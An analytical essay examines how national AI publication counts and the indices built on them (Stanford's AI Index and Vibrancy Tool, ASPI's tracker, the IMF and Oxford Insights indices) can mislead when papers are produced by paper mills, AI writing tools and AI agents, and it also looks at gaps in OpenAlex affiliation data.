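# Publication counts as indicators of national AI strength when papers are machine-produced

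## What paper counts are meant to show about a country

Governments, think tanks and forecasters often compare countries' strength in artificial intelligence (AI) by counting research papers and their citations. China leads the world in AI papers, citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The United States leads in notable models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for their performance, historical importance or citations.

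A country can rank differently on papers and on AI models, and both rankings can be right, since writing papers and building models are different activities. Readers go wrong when they mistake one ranking for the other. A publication count is the number of papers that a database credits to a country in a given field and year. For decades, a rising count was decent evidence that a country was doing more research. Paper mills, AI writing tools and AI agents have since made papers much easier to produce, so a count can now rise without any improvement in the country's abilities.

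### Why papers became an indicator

An indicator is roughly a statistic that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, according to *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, which covers the figures governments use to track social conditions. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission, adds that an indicator can show where a country stands relative to others, and that regular measurement shows the direction of change.

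People use publication counts to judge which countries lead in AI and which are gaining. Machine-produced papers distort these two judgments differently. For a ranking, how unevenly they inflate countries' output matters more than how much they inflate it. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 AI papers, 400 from country A and 200 from country B. If machine-produced papers raise every country's output by a fifth, A still has 40% of the total and B still has 20%, and only the upward trend is misleading. If they raise only B's output, by half, A's share falls to about 36% and B's rises to about 27%, although neither country has learned anything new.

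Papers came to be used as a national indicator largely because they leave public records. Journals publish each paper's date and its authors' names and employers, so counting papers doesn't depend on companies disclosing how good their engineers are. The US National Science Board issued its first volume of science indicators in 1973. *S&E publications, by selected country* (2026), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, gives country figures for 2002 to 2024. NCSES's data cover every region, country and economy, according to the notes to its *S&E publications, by selected country and rest of world* (2026). NCSES's *Discovery*, an overview of research spending and output, calls publications "important indicators" of how American science performs against the rest of the world.

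Figures with that reach soon have consequences. In *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, Martin (1996) recalled that he and John Irvine began assessing Britain's "big science" laboratories in 1978, when these took about half of one research council's science budget. A threat of legal action delayed their first main paper until 1983.

### What a count could stand for

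A reader could take a publication count as a measure of a country's research activity, its research quality, or its ability to build and use advanced AI. The case for using the count is strongest for activity, weaker for quality, and weakest for ability.

Paper counts are most safely read as a measure of research activity. Martin used the word "activity" more strictly, for the inputs to research such as scientists, funding and equipment, and used "production" for the body of results. He thought paper counts a reasonable measure of production but a much less adequate measure of progress, because most papers add very little to knowledge and a few add a great deal, and a count treats them alike. He called such a figure a "partial indicator" because it reflects progress but also unrelated things, such as how much a university's promotion rules reward publishing. Martin warned against assuming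 that these unrelated influences cancel out in a total as large as a country's. That assumption looks worst to me for national totals, because if every university in a country pays for papers, the distortions all push the count in the same direction.

Quality is harder to judge from a paper count, so analysts usually add citations, which have their own gaps. Martin distinguished a paper's quality (how well the researchers did the work) from its importance (the influence it would have if everyone knew of it) and its impact (the influence it actually has), and argued that citations come closest to measuring impact. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) applies the same reservation to AI, because citation numbers also depend on a field's size, its citing habits and the visibility of its researchers.

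Of the things paper counts are meant to show, the ability to build and use advanced AI is the furthest from what they measure directly. There is a sensible argument for the link. Research groups that produce papers also train people who go on to build systems, so a country with many papers should have many skilled people. Every step of that argument assumes that a person did the research. If an agent writes the paper, the country may not gain a researcher. Producing papers with agents is itself a way of using advanced AI, so it seems partly right to treat it as a kind of ability. But anyone with a subscription can run an agent that a foreign company built, so the count then measures adoption.

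### Why the cost of a paper matters

Economists call an action a costly signal when it shows that someone has a certain quality, because people without that quality would find the action too expensive. Suppose a published paper is worth 10 to a research group, in promotions and grants. A strong group spends 6 to produce one that reviewers will accept. A weak group would have to spend 15, so it doesn't try, and the number of papers reflects the number of strong groups. Now a new tool cuts all costs by two thirds, to 2 and 5. Both groups publish, and the count shows only how many groups exist. If the tool had cut costs by only a fifth, to 4.8 and 12, the weak group still wouldn't have published. Lower costs therefore don't weaken the signal until weak groups find papers worth writing.

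Something similar has happened in hiring. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reviews work by Galdin and Silbert (2025), who found that generative AI made tailored job applications a weaker signal and left employers less able to identify stronger workers. It also covers a theoretical result by Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in which strong candidates can still set themselves apart, but only by spending more to do so. If that carries over to science, strong groups will prove themselves through something harder to produce than a finished manuscript, and a national count will miss it because it records only that the paper exists.

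Reviewers still stand between a cheap manuscript and most journals. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, modelled what happens as they fall behind. Their "verification pressure" is the number of claims arriving, times the cost of checking one properly, divided by the checking that a community can do. While the pressure is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. At a pressure of 2 they can check half, and they judge the other half by cheap signs such as small benchmark gains or dense-looking technicality. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

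ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where q is the fraction that reviewers check and r is the variance of the error in the cheap signs divided by the variance of true value among the papers. With r at 1, doubling the pressure from 1 to 2 takes the correlation from 1 to 0.89, and doubling it again takes it to 0.80. With r at 4 the same steps give 0.71 and 0.55. The model is stylised (checking is either perfect or absent, and the errors have nothing to do with a paper's merit), so the direction deserves more trust than the decimals.

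Bichler and Gopal (2026) reach a related result about incentives in *Certification under Cheap Generation*. Reviewers who give some credit for polish may do little harm while polish is hard to produce. Once it becomes easy, the same habit can draw authors' effort away from substance.

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports 230,322 new submissions to arXiv, a public server for research manuscripts, in the first eight months of 2026, up from 181,595 in the same months of 2025. Mathematics submissions stayed within 2% of a weighted mix of other fields every year from 2022 to 2025, then ran 11.9% above it in 2026. The timing fits AI tools becoming good enough for routine use, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Nee and colleagues also distinguish volume from "knowledge value", which covers qualities such as correctness,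 novelty and reuse. Some of the additional mathematics may be very good, but the count doesn't measure its quality.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The weight and number of nails a Soviet factory made were both fair summaries of its output until planners turned them into targets. A factory then did best by making the largest nails it could if the target was weight, and the smallest if it was number.

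Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. The familiar wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Her article, *'Improving ratings'*, dealt with audits of British universities, so the slogan has been about academics for most of its history. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The nail factory shows both effects, since its statistics go wrong and the country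 runs short of useful nails.

Researchers applied this reasoning to papers well before language models existed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment and the Leiden Manifesto both urged institutions to judge the content of research. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* analyzes more than 120 million papers and presents the results as an example of Goodhart's law.

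It is less settled whether such pressure makes a whole country's research worse. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler studied Australia, which had tied university funding to publication counts. The country's share of papers in a major citation index rose by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell from sixth of 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. A later reanalysis with longer time series, *Perverse effects of output based research funding*, rejected her main conclusions and found that quality had improved along with output. The reanalysis has better data, and it weakens any claim that rewarding papers must harm research. It does not settle what happens now that machines can produce papers, because Australian academics in the 1990s generally had to do more research to publish more.

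In the literature on AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as an "extremal" Goodhart effect, where optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which it used to track the goal, often with little warning. Forecasters learned the relationship between papers and ability from years when people wrote all the papers, so they have no particular reason to expect it to hold outside those years.

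### Three routes to a cheap paper

An AI-assisted paper reports research that people did, with a language model drafting or editing the text, and it may be sound. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after language editing, and they point out that editing can make a contribution easier to assess. Good scientists who write English with difficulty used to face a language barrier that had nothing to do with their science, and removing it could make publication counts slightly more accurate.

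A paper mill is a business that sells manuscripts or places on author lists. Paper mills and the wider habit of gaming publication numbers both predate language models, and Biagioli and Lippman (2020) edited a collection of essays on that habit. A mill can cut its costs by using AI, but with or without AI, the buyer gets credit for work they did not do.

An agent-written paper is one whose research and text come mainly from an AI system working on its own. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) describe tools ranging from citation helpers to systems that produce entire papers. They warn that publication counts could stop reflecting scientific progress as the cost of producing a plausible manuscript approaches zero, though they say their account of the risks is deliberately exaggerated.

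Machine-produced papers are those whose text, analysis or whole content came from AI, whatever their quality. Bichler and Gopal distinguish papers that report research nobody performed, which integrity checks can catch, from papers by AI systems that really ran their experiments, for which the open question is whether the results matter.

### Four tests for an indicator

Martin proposed using paper counts alongside other partial indicators, comparing only similar institutions, and trusting a conclusion when the indicators converged. Their agreement is reassuring only if they can go wrong independently, so each indicator needs to be examined separately, using the same four questions.

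1. Does it track AI ability? When a country's figure rises, its models or its use of AI should improve too, ideally afterwards. A good historical correlation helps, but for papers most of that history comes from before the cost fell.

2. How cheaply can someone inflate it? This depends on the price of one more unit and on who gains from adding it. A data centre is expensive to fake, but a bare count of data centres treats a small one like a huge one.

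3. Can an analyst credit it to the right country? NCSES assigns papers by the institutional addresses of their authors. That works well for a university and less well for a company with laboratories on three continents, and a model that one country's firm trains on chips in another country raises the same difficulty.

4. How complete and current is it? The NCSES series in the 2026 edition stops at 2024, which is a long gap in this field. Secrecy is a problem as well. Stanford HAI reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing training code, parameter counts and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems, so some of the most important work in AI now leaves little trace in the public record.

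## How a country's share of AI papers is calculated

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States. It assigns the largest share, 39.3%, to no country because the underlying database did not show where those papers' authors worked.

To calculate a country's share of AI papers, an analyst collects records of papers, decides which are about AI, finds each author's country, assigns credit to the countries, and divides each country's credit by the world total. The choices made in these steps can change a country's share by several percentage points even if its researchers' work stays the same.

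### Collecting the records

Stanford HAI starts from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million research publications, and keeps only papers in English. A paper published in Chinese or Portuguese therefore adds nothing to its country's figure. Language models have made it easier to publish in English, and *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists* (2025) reports that their use has grown most where English isn't the main language. A paper that a Brazilian researcher would once have published in Portuguese can now enter the count in English, with no extra research behind it.

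The count also includes preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post before, or without, formal review. About 62,500 of the roughly 258,000 AI papers in 2024, nearly a quarter, were in repositories such as arXiv and may never have been reviewed. A paper counts toward the year of its latest version, so a manuscript posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024 counts for 2024.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

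OpenAlex sorts papers into about 4,500 topics with a model that uses the title, abstract, journal name and citation links. Stanford HAI runs the papers sorted into computer science through the CSO Classifier, which compares each title and abstract with an automatically built map of about 15,000 computer science topics, 2,369 of them related to AI. The program searches first for direct mentions of a topic, then for wording with a similar meaning. An abstract that mentions "prompt engineering" would match in the first search, and one that describes the practice in other words might match in the second. The program then drops outliers and adds the broader fields that contain the remaining topics. By this method, 40.9% of all computer science papers in 2024 were AI papers.

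Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledged that counting only computer science papers probably makes the total too low, because it leaves out papers by social scientists and others who use AI methods in their own fields. A country that mostly applies AI in medicine or agriculture would look weaker in this count than one with large computer science departments.

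### Finding each author's country

The country comes from the affiliation, the line on a paper that names the author's employer. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) explains that OpenAlex stores one location for the affiliation text and another for the institution, which it identifies by matching the employer to a public registry of research organisations. The affiliation location covers more papers. Where a paper gives no affiliation, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's most recent publications, so a researcher who has just moved from Toronto to Shenzhen could still be counted under Canada.

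Some of the results are wrong. McCurley (2025), in *bad data quality for affiliations*, a post on the OpenAlex users' forum, complained that the database had listed him at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where he did not work. One misplaced researcher hardly affects a national total, but errors can also be systematic. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) examines an abnormal trend in China's English-language papers, using about 43 million publications from the ten largest producers between 2000 and 2023. It offers two possible explanations, that OpenAlex assigns institutions to the wrong country and that the set of journals and other sources it covers has changed over time. Either would alter China's paper count without any change in Chinese research.

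### Assigning credit and dividing

If a paper has two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university, each country's credit depends on the counting method. Whole counting, which Stanford HAI uses, gives every country on the paper one full credit, so the United States and China each get 1. Fractional counting splits a single credit among the authors, so the United States gets two thirds and China one third. If the author at the Chinese university also lists an American laboratory, fractional counting divides that author's third equally between the two countries, giving the United States five sixths and China one sixth, while the whole counts stay the same.

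The choice between whole and fractional counting matters most for countries whose researchers often have co-authors abroad. Suppose researchers in country A write 100 papers on their own, while researchers in B and C write 100 papers together, with one author from each country on every paper. Whole counting gives each country 100 credits, a third of the world total. Fractional counting gives A 100 credits and B and C 50 each, which raises A's share to half. Both methods are defensible, since whole counting measures how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting measures how much of the work it accounts for, on the rough assumption that co-authors contribute equally.

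Under whole counting, the joint paper above generates two credits, so national shares of papers would add up to more than 100%. The shares in the AI Index add up to 100%, so the denominator appears to be the total number of credits, with the unknown group counted as one more country. If so, China's 17.8% is a share of credits rather than papers. This would also explain why the AI Index gives the unknown share as 39.3% in its chart of countries and 37.3% in its chart of world regions. Regrouping countries into regions changes the number of credits but not the number of papers without a country.

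### The papers without a country

The unknown group lowers every country's published share. If *k* is a country's share of the credits that have a known country, and *u* is the unknown share, then the published share is

s = k × (1 − u)

For China in 2024, *s* is 17.76% and *u* is 39.25%, so *k* is 29.2%. The same calculation gives 12.0% for the United States. The table applies it to the two latest editions, whose newest data are for 2023 and 2024.

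| | Published share, 2023 | Published share, 2024 | Share of known, 2023 | Share of known, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | | |

Dropping the unknown papers is also a guess, since it assumes that their authors are spread across countries in the same way as other authors. There are reasons to doubt this. In 2023 the unknown papers made up 20.7% of publications but drew only 7.5% of citations, so they were not a random sample of AI research. Coverage also varies with the kind of paper. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* found country information for 56% of everything in OpenAlex in November 2024, 70% of the papers it could link to later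 patents, and 95% of those on the shortest path from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent.

If Chinese authors wrote only 20% of the unknown papers, China's true share for 2024 would be about 25.6%. If they wrote 40%, it would be about 33.5%. China would lead the United States in either case. To erase that lead, the American share of the unknown papers would have to exceed the Chinese share by about 27 percentage points, but among the known papers it is 17 points lower. The order of India and the United States is less certain. India leads by a quarter of a point in the published figures, and the United States would pass it if it had written just 0.7 points more of the unknown papers than assumed.

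Other series have the same gap but handle it differently. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses country shares from the OECD, which counts fractionally and also draws on OpenAlex. Only about 51% of the AI publications there have affiliations, and the shares cover only those papers. OECD and AI Index shares therefore differ in both their counting rules and their treatment of papers without affiliations.

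### Where the figure of 23.2% comes from

Some press reports on the 2026 edition gave China's share as 23.2%, but that figure is from the 2025 edition and covers papers from 2023, when the unknown share was 20.7%.

China's share is more than five points lower in the second edition, a year later, but by this calculation missing metadata accounts for the whole apparent fall. China's share of the known papers is 29.2% in both years, while the unknown group doubles from about 50,000 papers to 101,000. Multiplying the published shares by the world totals therefore shows China's output falling from about 56,000 papers to about 46,000, even though the world's rises by 6%. These counts are approximate because the shares are of credits.

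The US share follows much the same pattern. The text of the 2026 edition reports a fall of 3 percentage points, but the charts in the two editions show a fall of 1.9. Growth in the unknown group lowered the share by about 2.2 points, and a small gain among the known papers raised it by 0.3. Europe's share does seem to have fallen a little, since about 0.6 points of its 4.2-point drop remain after the correction.

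Stanford HAI itself thinks the jump in unknown papers probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. Better evidence comes from *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025), a University of Göttingen library study of more than 13 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 version of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles from 2023 named an institution. Coverage dropped sharply for articles from 2024 onwards, eventually to 61%. Author data did not decline in the same way, so the papers were still listed with their authors' names.

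Jahn found that changes in coverage differed by publisher, which makes the shares harder to correct. Coverage of Wiley's journals held steady between the versions he compared, while Elsevier's collapsed. He suggests this is partly because Wiley shares affiliations through Crossref, a registry to which publishers send the details of their papers, while Elsevier and Springer Nature don't. A country whose researchers favour Elsevier journals has therefore lost more papers to the unknown group than one whose researchers favour Wiley.

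The AI Index contains a hint of this kind of distortion. Its breakdown by sector, which leaves out papers with unknown affiliations, shows the academic share of AI papers falling from 84.9% for 2023 to 68.1% for 2024. Universities don't leave a field that fast, so either OpenAlex reclassified many institutions or the papers with known affiliations were of a different kind from the year before. The match between the two 29.2% figures is therefore good evidence that China's share did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it stayed the same.

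### What OpenAlex changed afterwards

In November 2025, OpenAlex replaced its software with a rewrite named Walden and announced that this added 190 million works, including datasets and software (OpenAlex, 2025). Stanford HAI does not date the version of the database it used in its description of its method, so it is hard to know which of the later changes its figures include.

In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) compared the September 2025 version of OpenAlex with one from February 2026, for publications from 2018 to 2024 in all fields. Records from repositories rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while records that OpenAlex labels as conference publications fell by 42%. The number of journal articles barely changed overall, but the number for 2024 rose by 3.2%. Stanford HAI reported that AI papers grew by 6.3% in 2024, down from 19.7% the year before. If AI articles followed the general pattern,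 the revision raised the 2024 total by about half as much as that year's reported growth, and some of the apparent slowdown may come from papers that OpenAlex had not yet indexed.

Walden at first made the country problem worse. In Jahn's sample, it had affiliations for about 1.3 million fewer articles than the previous version, and it listed an institution for only 6.3% of Elsevier's articles from 2025. Augustyn (2026) reported in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* that 27% of the documents in the February 2026 version had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. An article without a topic has no field, so a filter for computer science excludes it.

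According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), by April the staff had restored institutions for about 20 million works and cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works awaiting topics. They had also applied some 165,000 affiliation corrections from a tool run by a French ministry, which suggests that a government can raise its country's count a little by correcting its records. They had yet to fix missing country codes for institutions and faulty language detection for arXiv papers, both of which affect steps in the AI Index calculation.

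One user's audit, *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, gives an idea of the combined effect. It found that a university's count of 2024 publications rose 19%, from 7,951 in November 2025 to 9,492 in May 2026. Because the totals have changed, rerunning the AI Index method would probably find fewer unknown papers and a higher published share for most countries, including China, whose 17.8% would rise even with no new Chinese papers.

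### ASPI's method

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, ranks countries by their research in 64 technologies. ASPI (2024) counted journal and conference papers from 2003 to 2023 in Web of Science, a commercial database, and excluded book reviews, letters and retracted papers. Web of Science is narrower than OpenAlex, another database, and represents poorer countries less well. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists* cites a comparison by Maddi and colleagues that found relatively more papers from low-income and lower-middle-income countries in OpenAlex than in Web of Science or Scopus.

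ASPI counts only the high-impact papers in these records, meaning the 10% most cited among papers of the same year. It counts them fractionally, dividing each paper equally among its authors and each author's share among the institutions they list. On a five-author paper, an author who lists two institutions earns 10% of a credit for each. ASPI defends this method by saying that fractional credit better predicts who will win a Nobel Prize. That is evidence about individual scientists, and the case for using the method on countries rests more on how it divides credit for joint papers.

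ASPI has also spent years matching the different names used for the same institution, a task the AI Index leaves mostly to OpenAlex. ASPI's dictionary of more than 2,000 institutions merges spellings, aliases and successor companies, so research from Pratt & Whitney and Raytheon counts for RTX, which now owns both.

For its charts over time, ASPI divides the number of high-impact papers a country has accumulated since 2003 by the world's accumulated total. This share changes slowly. If a country had 20% of 100,000 accumulated papers and then wrote 40% of the next 10,000, its share would rise only to about 21.8%. A sudden surge of easily produced papers therefore has less effect on the share, but a real advance also takes longer to show up.

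### Where machine-produced papers enter

Most machine-produced papers enter the count when the records are collected. The AI Index can count an agent-written manuscript as soon as it is in a repository that OpenAlex covers and OpenAlex has processed it, but ASPI can count it only after a journal or conference accepts it. Peer review is the first filter that might exclude such a paper, and it covers only part of the AI Index total. The language rule doesn't exclude any of these papers, and AI translation and editing bring in papers that it used to exclude.

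The CSO Classifier uses titles and abstracts, which are the easiest parts of a paper for a language model to write. It can remove a machine-produced paper about heart disease as off-topic, but it accepts one about neural networks even if nobody trained a network.

When papers are assigned to countries, some low-effort papers drop out of the country counts by accident. A manuscript without a usable affiliation goes into the unknown group, where it adds to no country's count but still enlarges the total by which every country's credits are divided. Paper mills gain most when credit is assigned. If a mill sells places on one paper to buyers in three countries, whole counting gives each country a full credit, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them.

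Removing retracted papers, as ASPI does, catches fraud that a journal has already found and acted on by the time of the download. Stanford HAI's description of its method mentions no such step. The citation threshold filters out more, because a paper that nobody cites will not reach the top 10%. But uncited papers still increase the number of other papers that qualify. If a field publishes 100,000 papers in a year, 10,000 count as high-impact. Adding 20,000 machine-produced papers with no citations expands the top 10% to 12,000, so 2,000 papers that would have missed the cut now make it. The countries whose researchers wrote those 2,000 papers gain, and they may not be the countries that produced the extra papers.

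## Who uses paper counts to compare countries, and how much weight they carry

Comparisons of countries differ widely in how much they depend on paper counts. ASPI ranks countries on papers alone. In Stanford HAI's overall ranking, papers and citations make up about 12% of the score, which is enough to change the order in the middle of the table but not the top two places. In broader indices of AI readiness, papers make up a few percent of the score. Governments and state media also quote the counts directly, often beside figures that suggest the opposite.

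### ASPI's rankings

China published the most high-impact papers in 66 of 74 technologies between 2020 and 2024, and the United States led in the other eight, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist. Asia Times reports that China led in 57 of 64 technologies for 2019–23 and only three of 64 for 2003–07. The tracker's 2026 update, which covers 2021–25, raises China's total to 69 of 74. Natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, is one of three technologies in which China overtook a narrow American lead, according to The Strategist's article announcing the update, also titled *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*.

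ASPI says its tracker measures research performance and "not a country's overall strength in critical technologies". But it also treats five years of high-impact papers as a "lead indicator" of future capability, and its policy advice depends on that much stronger claim.

Some results show why the caveat is needed. In the 2026 update, Iran ranks among the top five countries in eight technologies and Japan in only three, but few buyers of industrial equipment would put Iran ahead of Japan. According to ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, China accounts for around 75% of high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines, up from virtually nothing in 2005. Yet China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. Chinese engines may follow the research, but the paper count can't confirm that they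 will.

ASPI also rates each technology's "technology monopoly risk". The risk is high when one country publishes more than three times as many high-impact papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in that technology. By this rule, 41 technologies are at high risk of a Chinese monopoly, up from 33 a year earlier. Four of them are in ASPI's AI category, including advanced data analytics and machine learning, which are newly rated high-risk.

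Both conditions are cut-offs, so a small change in the count can change the rating. Suppose the leading country has 2,900 high-impact papers and eight of the top ten institutions, and the runner-up has 1,000 high-impact papers. Another 101 high-impact papers for the leader, an increase of 3.5%, would move the technology into the high-risk group. Extra papers from the runner-up would have the opposite effect. India now ranks second, ahead of the United States, in 16 of the technologies that China leads, so an inflated Indian count in those fields would make China look less dominant.

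Whether a country meets the condition on institutions depends partly on what ASPI counts as one institution. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ranks first in 30 technologies, runs more than a hundred research institutes. Listing them separately could raise or lower the number of the ten places that China fills.

"Monopoly" is also an odd word for a lead in published research, because anyone can read the papers. Any danger must come from things readers can't get from the papers, such as experienced researchers and well-equipped laboratories. ASPI's 2025 update found that the United States employed the largest share of the researchers who wrote the most cited papers, for both the top 1% and the top 10%. ASPI traced these researchers through ORCID, a registry where researchers create their own profiles, so a country whose researchers seldom register would look weaker than it is. Even so,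 ASPI's ranking by where leading researchers work differs from its ranking by papers, which China leads.

The 2026 article concludes that in many fields other countries should now focus less on competing with China and more on avoiding reliance on its technology. It calls for more research spending and for alliances such as Australian membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. More research spending may be sensible for other reasons, but the warning about dependency needs evidence about who can make the technology, and ASPI itself plans to add patents to the tracker.

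Others also tend to omit the caveat when they repeat the findings. Asia Times opened its report on the 2025 update by saying that China leads the world in nearly 90% of "critical technologies", without mentioning research in that sentence. The Chinese commentators it quoted accused ASPI of exaggerating a Chinese threat on behalf of arms companies and Western governments, but did not dispute its paper counts.

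*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* also compares countries by paper counts alone, without ASPI's citation threshold. In its data, the 27 countries now in the EU produced 29.5% of the world's AI papers in 2000, the United States and China were almost level in 2016 and 2017, and India reached about 10% in 2025. These figures are useful for comparing output, but "Dominating" is a strong word for a large share of papers.

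### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI publishes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a composite index that weights several indicators and adds them into a single score. The 2024 edition lists every weight. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, scored 36 countries for 2023 on 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. The United States came first with 70.06 points out of 100, followed by China with 40.17, the United Kingdom with 27.21 and India with 25.54.

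The calculation first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

x = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

Each pillar's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the total score is a weighted average of the pillars. The research and development pillar has 28.57% of the total weight. Within that pillar, journal papers, journal citations, conference papers and conference citations together account for 29 of the 70 units of weight. Papers and citations can therefore contribute at most 0.2857 × 29/70, or 11.8 points out of 100.

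Another 5.7 points come from a pillar called "Responsible AI", which only counts submissions on that subject to six conferences. Fattorini and colleagues gave this pillar a low weight, partly because it might overlap with research and development. They also say submissions can't fully represent how responsibly a country develops AI.

Four senior members of the AI Index team set the weights separately, and the tool uses the median of their choices. They gave less weight to indicators with incomplete data. Data on papers and citations covered all 36 countries in every year from 2017 to 2023, whereas data on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) covered 42% of the countries in 2023. Data on AI job postings covered 39% and got no weight. The team also considered measuring how many businesses use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries. Papers seem to get some of their weight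 because data on them is easy to collect for every country.

China published the most AI journal papers in 2023, which earned it the full 3.3 points for that indicator. It also produced 15 notable models to the United States' 61, which earned it about 0.9 of the 3.7 points available for notable models, assuming that at least one of the 36 countries produced none.

#### What happens if papers are dropped

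Based on the published totals, removing the points for papers and citations would leave the United States first and China second, however many of those points each country had earned. Even if China had earned all of them, it would keep 28.3, more than the United Kingdom's full total of 27.2. The United States would keep at least 58.2.

This test subtracts the points outright. Setting the four weights to zero in the online tool would instead shift that weight to the remaining research indicators, including patents, where China leads, and notable models, where it doesn't. Removing the Responsible AI pillar as well would lower China's worst case to 22.6, below the United Kingdom. But that case assumes China also led in Responsible AI submissions, when the United States actually did.

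Papers matter more lower in the ranking. Only 9.1 points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, less than the 11.8 points a country can get from papers and citations. India led the world in conference citations, which gave it 2.86 points, slightly more than its 2.82-point lead over the fifth-place United Arab Emirates. Fattorini and colleagues themselves advise readers to treat ranks below the top few more flexibly.

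The scaling formula also means that extra papers from the leading country lower other countries' scores. The leader already scores 100 on an indicator, so publishing more can't raise its own score. Suppose the leader publishes 1,000 journal papers, a second country publishes 500 and the lowest publishes none. The second country scores 50. If machine-produced papers take the leader to 1,250 and the second country still publishes 500, the second country's score falls to 40. It loses about 0.33 points from its total, which is more than the gap between fifth and sixth place in the 2023 ranking.

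#### India's jump from seventh to third

In November 2025, Stanford HAI released a new edition of its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, with data through 2024. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a streamlined set of indicators. AI Spectrum India reports that the number of indicators used for scoring fell from 42 to 23, and it attributes China's second place to the country's dominance in publications, patents and citations.

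India ranked third in the new edition of Stanford's AI vibrancy index, with 21.59 points. Priyank Kharge, a minister in the Indian state of Karnataka, said the improved ranking reflected progress in areas including research and talent, according to Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025). India reportedly rose four places, from seventh for 2023, but the 2024 edition had ranked it fourth for that year. The United Kingdom's 2023 rank was also revised, from third to sixth, according to figures in India Weekly. The revision moved both countries down three places without any change in what they had done. India climbed one place from the 2023 rank that Stanford first published.

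### Other composite indices

Oxford Insights, a consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which scores how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. According to *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025), AI research papers are one of five equally weighted indicators in the innovation capacity group, which is one of three equally weighted groups in the technology pillar, which is one of three equally weighted pillars. Papers are therefore worth 1/5 × 1/3 × 1/3 of the score, or about 2.2 points in 100, which is all a country would gain by rising from last in the world to first on papers.

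The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses papers less directly in its AI Preparedness Index. One of the index's four parts covers innovation and economic integration, and one of that part's six indicators combines scientific publications with patents. If the six indicators count equally, the combined one is worth about 4.2 points out of 100, and papers account for only part of that.

| Index | Where papers enter | Most they can contribute, out of 100 |
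|---|---|---|
| ASPI tracker | The whole ranking | 100 |
| Stanford's Innovation Index, a part of the Vibrancy Tool | Papers and citations | 25.9 |
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, 2024 edition | Papers and citations | 11.8 |
| The same tool | Responsible AI conference submissions | 5.7 |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | One indicator, shared with patents | 4.2 |
| Oxford Insights readiness index | AI research papers | 2.2 |

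The Innovation Index in the table uses only Stanford's research and infrastructure indicators, so papers carry more than twice their usual weight. Readers who want to know how well a country can invent new AI would naturally turn to this score, but it is the part of the tool that machine-produced papers could distort most.

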